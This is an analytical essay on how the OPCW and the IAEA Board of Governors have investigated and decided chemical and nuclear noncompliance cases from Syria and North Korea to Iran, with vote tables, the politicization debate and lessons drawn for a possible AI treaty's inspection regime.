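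Most governments regard the new cooperation as genuine. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under OPCW verification by September.

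### Was it worth separating "whether" from "who"?

The Fact-Finding Mission was forbidden to name the culprit, and this narrow mandate gained it access that the IIT did not have. Assad's government let the mission into Douma in 2018 but refused the IIT entry to Syria. The mission had collected almost all of the samples that the IIT used to examine the Douma attack. Without the mission's work, the IIT would have had much less evidence when it named the culprit. Dividing the work also meant that a second group, with new experts, checked the mission's conclusions.

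The main cost was time.

| Attack | Report on whether it happened | Report on who did it | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24 and 25 March 2017 | June 2018 | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | May 2018 | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | March 2019 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | January 2022 | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

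Evidence disappeared in the meantime. Syria moved the two Douma cylinders to what it called a secure location, and in July 2021 it notified the OPCW that they no longer existed. But separating fact-finding from attribution does not have to be this slow. At Khan Shaykhun, the Fact-Finding Mission reported within three months of the attack, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism named the user within seven. Much of the later delay came from Syria's refusal to cooperate and from Russia's veto, which for months left nobody with the authority to name a user.

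The two questions were also hard to keep apart. In Douma only the government's side had aircraft, so a finding that the cylinders had fallen from the sky would practically identify the culprit. The Fact-Finding Mission's 2019 report came close to such a finding. It found the hole in the rooftop balcony consistent with an impact by the cylinder there, and it described the other cylinder passing through the ceiling and ending up on the bed. But it did not establish where the cylinders had been dropped from or by whom. The OPCW made no finding on that until January 2023, and in the meantime Henderson's leaked assessment offered a rival account. The mission could have published that assessment itself, with its reasons for disagreeing. Governments would still have argued about it, but with less reason to suspect a cover-up.

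Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same division if they found an illegal training run in a company's data centre and still had to establish whether the government had ordered it. The Syrian experience is a reason to report on the run first and on the government's role later. But the treaty should require the first inspectors to preserve evidence on both questions, because the logs that prove the run took place may also show which official approved it, and they may be gone by the time a second team arrives.

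## How has the IAEA decided cases of nuclear noncompliance?

The OPCW's investigators could name the Syrian air force as the attacker, but only the organisation's member states could find Syria in breach. The IAEA divides the work in much the same way. Its inspectors investigate, and its Board of Governors decides whether a state is in noncompliance. Since 1991 the Board has found six states in noncompliance with their safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In two other cases, South Korea and Egypt, the Board heard that the state had hidden nuclear work but made no finding of noncompliance.

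### What Article XII.C requires

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds noncompliance, it must report it to the Agency's members and the UN Security Council. The only real decision in the text is therefore whether to find noncompliance.

The article dates from 1956, when governments expected the Agency to supply nuclear equipment and to inspect what states did with it. Most inspections now take place under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty's standard inspection agreement is looser, since its paragraph 19 permits the Board to report a state but does not require it to.

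*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) describes several stages of screening that cases go through in practice but that the Statute does not mention. Inspectors first try to settle a problem with the plant's operator or the national authorities. If that fails, the problem goes to the head of the safeguards department, who sends the Director General a monthly list of open problems, most of them minor, such as broken equipment. The Director General may write to the government or call in its ambassador, and often tells the Board about a case in person before reporting it in writing. Agency experts also brief Board members informally, which gives the Director General a good idea of whether the members would support a finding of noncompliance.

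Since 2003 Directors General have also avoided the word "noncompliance" in their reports, describing "breaches" or "failures" and leaving the Board to decide whether they amount to noncompliance. This began when the United States was pressing for the word to be used in reports on Iran, and the Agency's lawyers advised that the Director General was not obliged to use it. Australia's delegation complained that the staff had let politics influence what should have been a technical recommendation. Findlay argues instead that avoiding the word keeps the staff out of a judgement that belongs to governments. Findlay's view is more convincing, provided that the reports give all the facts.

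### Should technical criteria decide?

The IAEA Statute does not define noncompliance, and the standard inspection agreement never uses the word. Taken literally, the term covers even a form submitted a week late. Someone therefore has to decide which failures are serious enough to report to the Security Council.

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, argues that technical criteria should settle most cases. Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, lists acts that clearly count as noncompliance, such as failing to declare nuclear material, producing it in secret, or obstructing inspectors. He also proposes that any special report on one state from the Director General to the Board should count as a report of noncompliance unless it expressly states otherwise. The Director General set a precedent for such a statement in 1981, when he told the Board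 that the Agency could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, but made clear that he was not accusing either state of a breach.

Goldschmidt worries mainly that inconsistent decisions help later violators. Iran, for example, argued that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council because the inspectors had never concluded that it was noncompliant. Goldschmidt rejects this argument but thinks the Agency's varying language made it easier to make. One objection to the proposal is that the staff might write fewer special reports if each one amounted to an accusation. Goldschmidt replies that the staff would not risk covering up something that later turned out to be a weapons programme.

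Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, calls this approach too rigid. Carlson argues that the Statute requires the Board to use its judgement, and that this judgement need not be political. In Carlson's view, the Board should ask whether a breach matters for the spread of nuclear weapons. Relevant facts include whether the state enriched uranium or separated plutonium (the two routes to bomb material), whether it meant to expand the work, and whether it obstructed inspectors. Carlson still wants the Board to be consistent and supports written guidelines, which Australia proposed in 2004. Findlay doubts that guidelines or definitions would settle much, because the difficult cases are ambiguous and governments would argue about what the new text meant.

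Goldschmidt and Carlson disagree less than they seem to. Goldschmidt would still let the Board decline to make a formal finding if the circumstances did not warrant one, and Carlson does not want the Board's discretion to be unlimited. In practice, Goldschmidt's rule would require the Board to justify leniency, while Carlson's would require its members to justify a finding. Goldschmidt's version seems better for consistency, because a lenient decision would at least leave a reason on record that the Board could cite or reject in later cases. Carlson's list also includes the state's overall record, which could work against consistency by allowing the Board to treat the same act differently depending on who committed it. A bad record is fair evidence of what a state probably intended, but members could also use it as an excuse to treat a rival more harshly than a friend.

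Article XII.C makes the dispute harder to resolve because it requires the IAEA to report every finding of noncompliance to the Security Council. A government that believes a state broke the rules may still oppose the finding because it doesn't want the Security Council involved. An AI treaty could avoid this by having its own council vote separately on whether a breach occurred and whether to refer it to another body.

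### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but it took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in May 1992, North Korea told them that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990.

Laboratories can test such a claim. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so the ratio between the two shows how many years (t) have passed since then:

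americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. North Korea's samples gave different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Inspectors initially found a difference of only 60 grams between the plutonium North Korea had reported and what they measured. The Agency did not count anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy, so a rule based on quantity alone would have ended the case. The safeguards staff argued at length about whether to tell the Director General, Hans Blix, before doing so. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought they should tell him because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more plutonium somewhere.

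Blix asked to "visit" two suspected waste sites, hoping this would sound less threatening than "special inspection", the formal term for access beyond routine inspections. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 it also refused a formal request. At a closed meeting on 22 February, the Board saw American satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank, the first intelligence of this kind it had seen. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed ordering a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board unanimously called on North Korea to open both sites.

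North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and four states abstaining. Governments could make that finding without deciding whether the satellite images were genuine or what the tank contained, because the images had been used to justify a request for access, which North Korea had clearly refused.

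### The building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel first admitted the strike in 2018. The United States did not give the IAEA its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor until April 2008, and the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that the delay had made the Agency "look like fools".

Inspectors reached the site in June 2008. Syria had already cleared away the ruins and put up another building, and it would not show them the debris. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria claimed the particles came from Israeli bombs, a weak explanation because uranium munitions use depleted uranium, which has a different mix of isotopes. It insisted the destroyed building had been a missile factory but supplied no documents to prove it, and it refused further access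 to the site.

The Agency could have requested a special inspection, as it had in North Korea, but it never did. Heinonen, who by then headed the safeguards department, supported the idea. ElBaradei thought it had no obvious legal basis, which Findlay finds odd given how much evidence of undeclared activity there was. In 2010 Heinonen told American diplomats that he doubted member states would back a request.

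In May 2011 a new Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The report's evidence included the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, its supply of cooling water from the Euphrates, and features that made no sense in a missile factory. A photograph from a member state suggested that Syria had disguised the building's shape. Yousry Abushady, an Agency inspector, argued that the design was impossible. According to Agency sources, the department heard the objection in full and then overruled it.

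On 9 June the Board found Syria in noncompliance for building an undeclared reactor and failing to supply its design. Seventeen members, less than half of the Board, voted in favour, while six voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) described the margin as nearly three to one, which is correct if only votes for and against are counted.

Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, supported a special inspection and thought that a Syrian refusal would have given the case "much more substance". The North Korean case supports his view. In 1993 the Board could rely on North Korea's undisputed refusal, while in 2011 its case against Syria had to rely on an expert judgement about a building that no longer existed. Syria had also refused access, but never in response to a formal demand for a special inspection.

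New evidence has come from samples inspectors took in 2024 at three other places with suspected links to the site. In September 2025 the Agency reported that samples from one of the three contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The government that replaced Assad's let inspectors return in June 2025 to take more samples, but had no information to explain the particles. Uranium oxide is a step on the way to reactor fuel, so the particles make a secret reactor programme more likely, but they came from a different place and cannot show what stood at Dair Alzour.

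### Four cases that ended more quietly

In April 1992 Romania's new government asked the Agency to inspect work by the former communist regime, which had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. Blix told the Board that this was noncompliance. The Board's chair recorded the noncompliance in a statement, without a vote, and the Board had Blix report it to the Security Council "for information purposes". ElBaradei later wrote that the new government wanted to discredit the old one.

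Libya's case was much more serious. In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its secret weapons programmes, and it told the Agency that it had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained plans for a nuclear weapon. ElBaradei reported that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply". In March 2004 the Board found noncompliance, praised Libya's cooperation, and reported the noncompliance to the Security Council for information only. Libya had wanted an assurance that nobody would use the report as grounds for military action, and governments also hoped that lenient treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate.

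In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned about other undeclared work, including plutonium experiments in the early 1980s. The government claimed it had neither known about nor authorised the experiments. ElBaradei called the failure to report them "a matter of serious concern". The Board's chair repeated that phrase in a summary of the discussion, noted that the quantities were small and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not adopt a resolution or report the case to the Security Council.

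The Egyptian case began when safeguards staff noticed descriptions of undeclared work in scientific publications. Egypt had failed to declare items including 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods. Between 1990 and 2003 it had also irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium, though it separated no plutonium. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, reported in February 2005 that these repeated failures were "a matter of concern". Again the Board adopted no resolution. Goldschmidt thinks both countries were plainly in noncompliance. He proposed that the Board correct the record by making findings for information only, but it has never done so.

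### Three tests of politicization

A finding is politicized when interests or alliances influence it despite having no bearing on whether the breach occurred. Governments rarely admit to this, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. Three useful tests are whether the Board treated similar cases the same way, whether votes followed alliances, and whether the finding went beyond the technical report.

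Romania and South Korea are the most similar of the eight cases. Both governments voluntarily disclosed laboratory-scale work and cooperated afterwards, but only Romania received a finding of noncompliance. Carlson's comparison of the cases suggests this was because only Romania's work had a weapons purpose. That purpose bears on how serious the breach was, but both states had broken the same duty to declare.

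Carlson also records no obstruction by South Korea, but Goldschmidt points out that South Korea had refused inspectors' requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Some American officials were eager to keep an ally from being classed with Iran, and South Korea lobbied in Washington against a referral. At the Board's meeting, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council. On this evidence, the Board probably treated similar cases differently. It spared South Korea, which had broken the rules, and such leniency is easier to overlook than a false accusation because nobody has a strong reason to complain. Finding against Romania had been politically easy, because it embarrassed only people who had already lost power.

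Countries' votes on Syria clearly matched their alliances. The United States, its NATO allies, Australia, Japan and South Korea cast 14 of the 17 votes in favour, and Russia and China voted against. The match was much weaker in 1993, when Russia did not oppose the finding against North Korea even though the two countries still had a Soviet-era alliance treaty. In 1991, Iraq held a seat on the Board and cast the only vote against the finding that it had broken its agreement.

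Governments that vote with their allies may still have weighed the evidence, since allies share intelligence and may honestly reach the same conclusion from it. Some governments also vote on whether the Security Council should deal with a case, rather than on the facts. Before the vote on Syria, Russia conceded that there might have been some wrongdoing but argued that a destroyed building posed no threat to peace, so the Security Council had no reason to deal with it. Because Article XII.C combines the finding with the referral, the vote count does not show how many governments doubted that the building was a reactor. Separate votes on the finding and the referral would make the count far more informative.

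Comparing a Board finding with the technical report has become harder because Directors General stopped using the word "noncompliance". The comparison should test whether the Board added facts. In the North Korean case the Board did not, because Blix's report had already concluded that the country was in noncompliance. In the Syrian case the Board turned "very likely a nuclear reactor" into a statement that Syria had built one. This is defensible if the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, but the Board would have been more honest to keep the Agency's degree of certainty. The Board can also find less than the report supports, as it did with South Korea and Egypt, where the Director General described repeated failures to meet legal obligations.

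This comparison assumes that the technical report is neutral, but governments try to shape it. In 1997 the Agency was preparing to report that it had few open questions left about Iraq's nuclear programme. The United States did not want the report to help countries that were seeking an end to sanctions. Robert Einhorn, an American official, travelled to Vienna several times to contest each issue that the Agency wanted to close. The Agency refused to keep more of them open. Former Agency officials disagree about how far ElBaradei later influenced reports. Heinonen thought that delays by the Agency's leadership had given guilty states time to repair the damage, while Tariq Rauf maintained that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report to the Board.

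### Would a higher threshold have changed the results?

The table shows seven votes in which the Board made a finding or reported a state to the Security Council. The figures up to 2011 come from Findlay, and those for the two latest votes come from OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board finds Iran not complying with obligations* and IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The table leaves out Romania and Libya, where the Board did not vote, and the resolutions of 1994 and 2003 that reported North Korea to the Council again.

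Two-thirds of the Board's 35 members would be 24 votes, and three-quarters would be 27.

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | With 24 votes needed | With 27 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, finding and referral, July 1991 | 31 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| North Korea, finding and referral, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Iran, finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
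| Iran, referral, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Syria, finding and referral, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Iran, finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Fails | Fails |
| Iran, referral, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Fails | Fails |

Findlay, writing in 2015, saw a steady decline in support and took it as strong evidence that the Board was becoming more political. The vote counts behind that claim (31, 28, 22 and 17) leave out the 27 votes for reporting Iran in 2006, and the 2026 vote drew more support than the one before it. Some of the decline may also reflect weaker evidence rather than stronger alliances. Inspectors had unusual powers in Iraq after its defeat in war, whereas in Syria they examined a site the government had already cleared.

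Either higher threshold would have blocked four of the seven decisions, including every finding since 1993. The last would have fallen one vote short of two-thirds. The four would have failed almost entirely because of abstentions. If only votes for or against had counted, all seven decisions would have passed at two-thirds, and only the Syrian decision, with 74 per cent, would have failed at three-quarters.

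Governments would probably have behaved differently under another voting rule. Some that abstained knew the resolution would pass without them, and might have supported it if their votes had been needed. Sponsors would also have bargained harder over the text. The table therefore shows which decisions lacked broad support, but it cannot show for certain which would have failed under a higher threshold. In Iran's case, a higher threshold might only have caused a delay, since 27 Board members voted for a referral less than five months after 22 voted for the finding.

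The IAEA's Board never voted on whether South Korea or Egypt was in noncompliance, so no voting threshold would have affected either case. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring its council to vote whenever the secretariat reports an undeclared data centre or a training run above the treaty's cap.

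## How political were the IAEA votes on Iran?

Four of the seven Board votes in the table concerned Iran, and Iran called all four political. The case began with an exile group's disclosure in 2002 and was still open when the Board met in November 2026. During that period the Board twice put off acting on evidence it already had, and once made a finding the day before a war began.

### The first finding

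On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Building the enrichment plant at Natanz in secret was probably not a breach, because the rules Iran had accepted by then did not require it to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

Inspectors found that Iran's earlier experiments had breached its safeguards agreement. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden its work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years. It had tested some of them with undeclared uranium and had separated a little plutonium. Iran had admitted most of this in October. ElBaradei added that he had so far seen no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme.

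On 26 November the Board strongly deplored these breaches but did not call them noncompliance. Five weeks earlier, the British, French and German foreign ministers had flown to Tehran and persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. A finding of noncompliance would have obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, and the Europeans feared that Iran would then end the suspension. The United States wanted a finding but settled for a warning about any further serious failures.

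The three governments wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not use its programme for weapons, and ultimately wanted Iran to end enrichment, according to an issue brief by Langenbach. Iran insisted on its right to peaceful nuclear energy. In August 2005 it rejected their offer and restarted a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September.

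The Board's resolution (text published by the Acronym Institute) based its finding of noncompliance on breaches described in ElBaradei's November 2003 report, so the main evidence was 22 months old. Iran's restart of the Isfahan plant prompted the Board to act when it did. The restart broke a voluntary promise to the Europeans but not the safeguards agreement, since inspectors were monitoring the plant.

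The Board postponed its report to the Security Council until February 2006, a few weeks after Iran had restarted enrichment research. Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had abstained in September 2005, voted in favour this time. Russia and China did so after the other permanent members promised that the Council would not act before March. Egypt voted in favour after the sponsors added a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. These were ordinary diplomatic bargains over timing and wording, and they did not change the Board's findings about Iran's conduct.

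### Did India trade its vote?

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to let India buy foreign reactors and nuclear fuel, although it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Congress first had to change American law. That September, shortly before the Board met, Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, warned of serious consequences for India if it disregarded American concerns about Iran. India had friendly relations with Iran and was negotiating to buy its gas, but IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists India among the 22 states that voted for the finding.

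The pressure became more open before the next vote. In January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that the nuclear deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India's foreign ministry protested and Mulford expressed regret, but India voted to report Iran the following week. A year later Stephen Rademaker, who had been a senior State Department arms control official at the time, told an audience in New Delhi that the United States had coerced both of India's votes.

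India's government denied that it had traded its votes. Explaining its September vote, it said it opposed declaring Iran noncompliant and did not consider the situation a threat to international peace. It said it supported the resolution because the text kept the case at the IAEA and left time for talks. This reason could not explain its February vote, which sent the case to the UN Security Council. Singh then told parliament that India had decided for itself and could not ignore secret nuclear suppliers in its neighbourhood, meaning the Pakistani network that had sold Iran centrifuge designs.

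The threats were public, so there is little doubt that India was under pressure. It is harder to establish whether the pressure affected its vote, because India may have had several reasons and named only the respectable ones. India's explanation of its 2005 vote is the most damaging evidence, because India said it disagreed with the finding it had voted for. Whatever India's motive, its vote should not have made anyone more confident that Iran had broken its agreement.

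India's support did not decide either result. Without it, the Board would still have made the finding by 21 votes to 1 and sent the report by 26 to 3. The United States probably wanted India's vote because a resolution backed only by Western countries and their allies would have looked less legitimate. A vote count cannot show this sort of trade, but countries' written explanations of their votes sometimes can, which is a reason to require them.

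### Uranium at three undeclared sites

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 and suspended them under a 2015 nuclear deal, which President Trump abandoned in 2018. In 2019 inspectors began asking Iran about uranium particles found at places it had never declared, including the Turquzabad warehouse that Israel had named. The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. In the last one, it asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a full assessment by spring 2025.

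On 31 May, Grossi delivered the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, and that these sites had belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had used the Turquzabad store from 2009 to 2018, then moved items from there to an unknown location. Some uranium from laboratory experiments between 1995 and 2000 was also still missing. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared stocks or still had it hidden.

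The Agency reached one conclusion in Iran's favour, that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared programme of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

On 12 June 2025 the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in noncompliance. According to the text that the IAEA released, the finding was based on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully with the investigation, so the Board did not have to decide what Iran had wanted the uranium for. The Board also invoked paragraph 19 of the standard inspection agreement, because the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons.

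The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* had already argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. But the Board did not accuse Iran of diversion, and neither of its grounds required proof of diversion. Iran also blamed the uranium traces on sabotage. In a statement to the Board, available on the IAEA website, Grossi said that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had tried to sanitise the sites.

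Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, as DW reported. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they owed the Agency money.

### Was the finding a pretext for war?

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, accused Grossi of writing a biased report that Western governments had turned into a resolution and Israel had then used as a pretext. Russia's foreign ministry said the resolution had in effect given Israel a green light.

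The finding probably did not cause the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to strike in April. The sponsors also did not choose the date of the Board's debate at short notice. The Board had asked for Grossi's report seven months earlier, before the United States and Iran began new talks on a nuclear deal, and June was its next regular meeting.

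But the sponsors could have waited, as they had in 2003. The Arms Control Association thought the evidence of violations was clear but warned that a resolution during the talks might provoke Iran and increase the risk of conflict. Britain, France and Germany had a reason to hurry, because their power to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 deal would expire in October.

Israel's main justification for the strikes, as Netanyahu gave it, was that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. That claim did not come from the Agency's report. Grossi told CNN a few days later that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. He also called the decision to attack political and said it had nothing to do with the Agency's conclusions.

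The sponsors have defended the finding as a response to Iran's conduct, saying in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that Iran had failed to address serious concerns for more than six years. The resolution also supported a diplomatic solution, including the American talks with Iran. That support looked insincere when the United States joined the bombing of Iran ten days after voting for the resolution.

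No public evidence shows that the sponsors sought the finding as cover for an attack. But they made the finding easier to misuse, because the resolution omits the Agency's conclusion that it had no credible indications of an ongoing secret programme. A reader of the resolution alone would learn that Iran had hidden material and destroyed traces, and that the Agency could not rule out diversion. An AI treaty should require its council to include the secretariat's main conclusions in any finding, even those that favour the accused.

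### Fifteen months before a report

The Board again postponed its report to the Security Council, this time for almost 15 months.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found noncompliance, postponed the report |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information about uranium stocks and bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the 2025 finding, postponed the report again |
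| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency in July 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran then let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but did not send the required report on the bombed ones, according to Grossi's statement in IAEA (2025).

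UN sanctions returned at the end of September, after Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal's procedure for restoring them. That procedure depended on Iran's failure to carry out the deal, not on the Board's finding. Russia and China called the move invalid, so the permanent members disagreed about which UN resolutions were in force.

The November resolution restored Grossi's duty to report on Iran's compliance with the revived UN resolutions. Russia, China and Niger opposed it, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement.

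On 27 February 2026 the Agency sent its members a report that drew attention to Isfahan, where Iran had stored near-bomb-grade uranium, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Report Says Iran Must Allow Inspections, Points at Isfahan* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The timing proves little about the report, because the Agency issues one before every quarterly meeting. The Agency then stopped almost all its inspections in Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

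In March, the Board took no action on the report to the Security Council. In June, it said it was ready to address the question but again did not refer the case to the Council. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States had bombed Iran again early that day.

In their September 2026 statement, the sponsors admitted that the Board "deferred its statutory reporting obligation" in June 2025, and they listed four later meetings at which it again sent no report. They said members wanted to give Iran time to change course. Iran, Russia and China objected that reporting Iran "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This objection is weak because the Statute requires a report after any finding of noncompliance, which makes the delay harder to justify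 than the report.

The delay was political, and it favoured Iran. It also let the sponsors bargain by threatening to carry out a legal duty. A treaty deadline of, say, 60 days for carrying out the duty would prevent this, although some members might then hesitate to vote for a finding during negotiations.

The Board had the same 35 members for the last three votes in the table. The number opposed stayed at three, while four votes moved from abstention to support. Some governments that had abstained therefore came to support action against Iran in a year when the United States was bombing it. They may have lost patience with Iran's refusals or given in to American pressure. The Board votes behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot easily tell why they changed their votes.

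### The uranium that inspectors cannot find

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons. Enrichment is the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the Agency counts 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. The stock therefore amounted to

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs

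if Iran enriched it further without losses. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified it since the strikes. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

Iran announced another enrichment plant on the day of the 2025 finding. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the Israeli attack stopped them, and the Agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports, however, that Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September 2026, days after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

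Grossi has kept asking for the rest. In June 2026 he insisted that inspections were going to happen, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In October he again asked for immediate access at the Security Council, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November Iran told the Agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the Agency to keep what it learned confidential.

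At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

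Najafi's argument is somewhat persuasive about the bombed buildings. Iran did not destroy them, and an attacker could use an inspector's report on what survived to choose its next targets. The United States, which has attacked these sites, also votes on whether Iran must open them. But danger at the sites does not explain why Iran has not submitted the written account of its uranium that its safeguards agreement requires. Iran could list quantities without letting inspectors near the damaged tunnels, though the list might still help an attacker.

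The June 2025 finding does not depend on any of this, because it concerned Iran's failure to explain the older traces. If the Board considers a new finding about the missing stockpile, it will have to decide how far the strikes excuse Iran. The standard inspection agreement has no rule on who bears the burden of proof when another country has bombed the evidence. The same question could arise under an AI treaty if one party sabotaged a rival's data centre and then accused the rival of hiding chips.

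### Political timing and accurate findings

Of the three tests of politicization, comparison with similar cases supports Iran's complaints the least. The Board found Libya noncompliant three months after Libya confessed, but waited 22 months after ElBaradei's report to find Iran noncompliant. It treated South Korea and Egypt more leniently than Iran, but their undeclared nuclear work was much smaller in scale.

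Votes followed alliances more closely in 2025 and 2026 than they had in 2006. Russia and China helped report Iran to the Security Council in 2006, when they still worked with the West on nuclear issues. By 2025 Russia was at war in Ukraine and had used Iranian drones there. The evidence does not explain why Russia and China changed their votes, since the inspectors themselves had taken samples at the undeclared sites. Burkina Faso and Niger, the only other states to oppose resolutions, had military governments with close ties to Russia, and the states that sponsored the resolutions were not neutral either.

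Neither finding went beyond the technical report it relied on. The 2005 resolution described breaches that ElBaradei had already reported, and the 2025 resolution cited Grossi's conclusions but left out an important one. In both cases, critics could fault the Board mainly for its timing and its selection of facts.

The main facts have held up. Iran admitted most of the undeclared work that ElBaradei described in 2003. In 2025 the Arms Control Association, which opposed a resolution at that time, still called the evidence of undeclared activities compelling. Iran has not explained the uranium traces to the Agency's satisfaction. Inspectors have been unable to test the 2025 conclusions further because Iran has not cooperated with that investigation since the strikes.

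One early suspicion turned out to be largely wrong. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, which suggested Iran might have secretly made material close to bomb grade. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Pakistan later supplied centrifuge parts for comparison, and in September 2005 the Agency reported that tests on them tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Three weeks later the Board made its first finding of noncompliance, based on the undeclared work Iran had admitted.

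## How do false accusations arise, and how are they settled?

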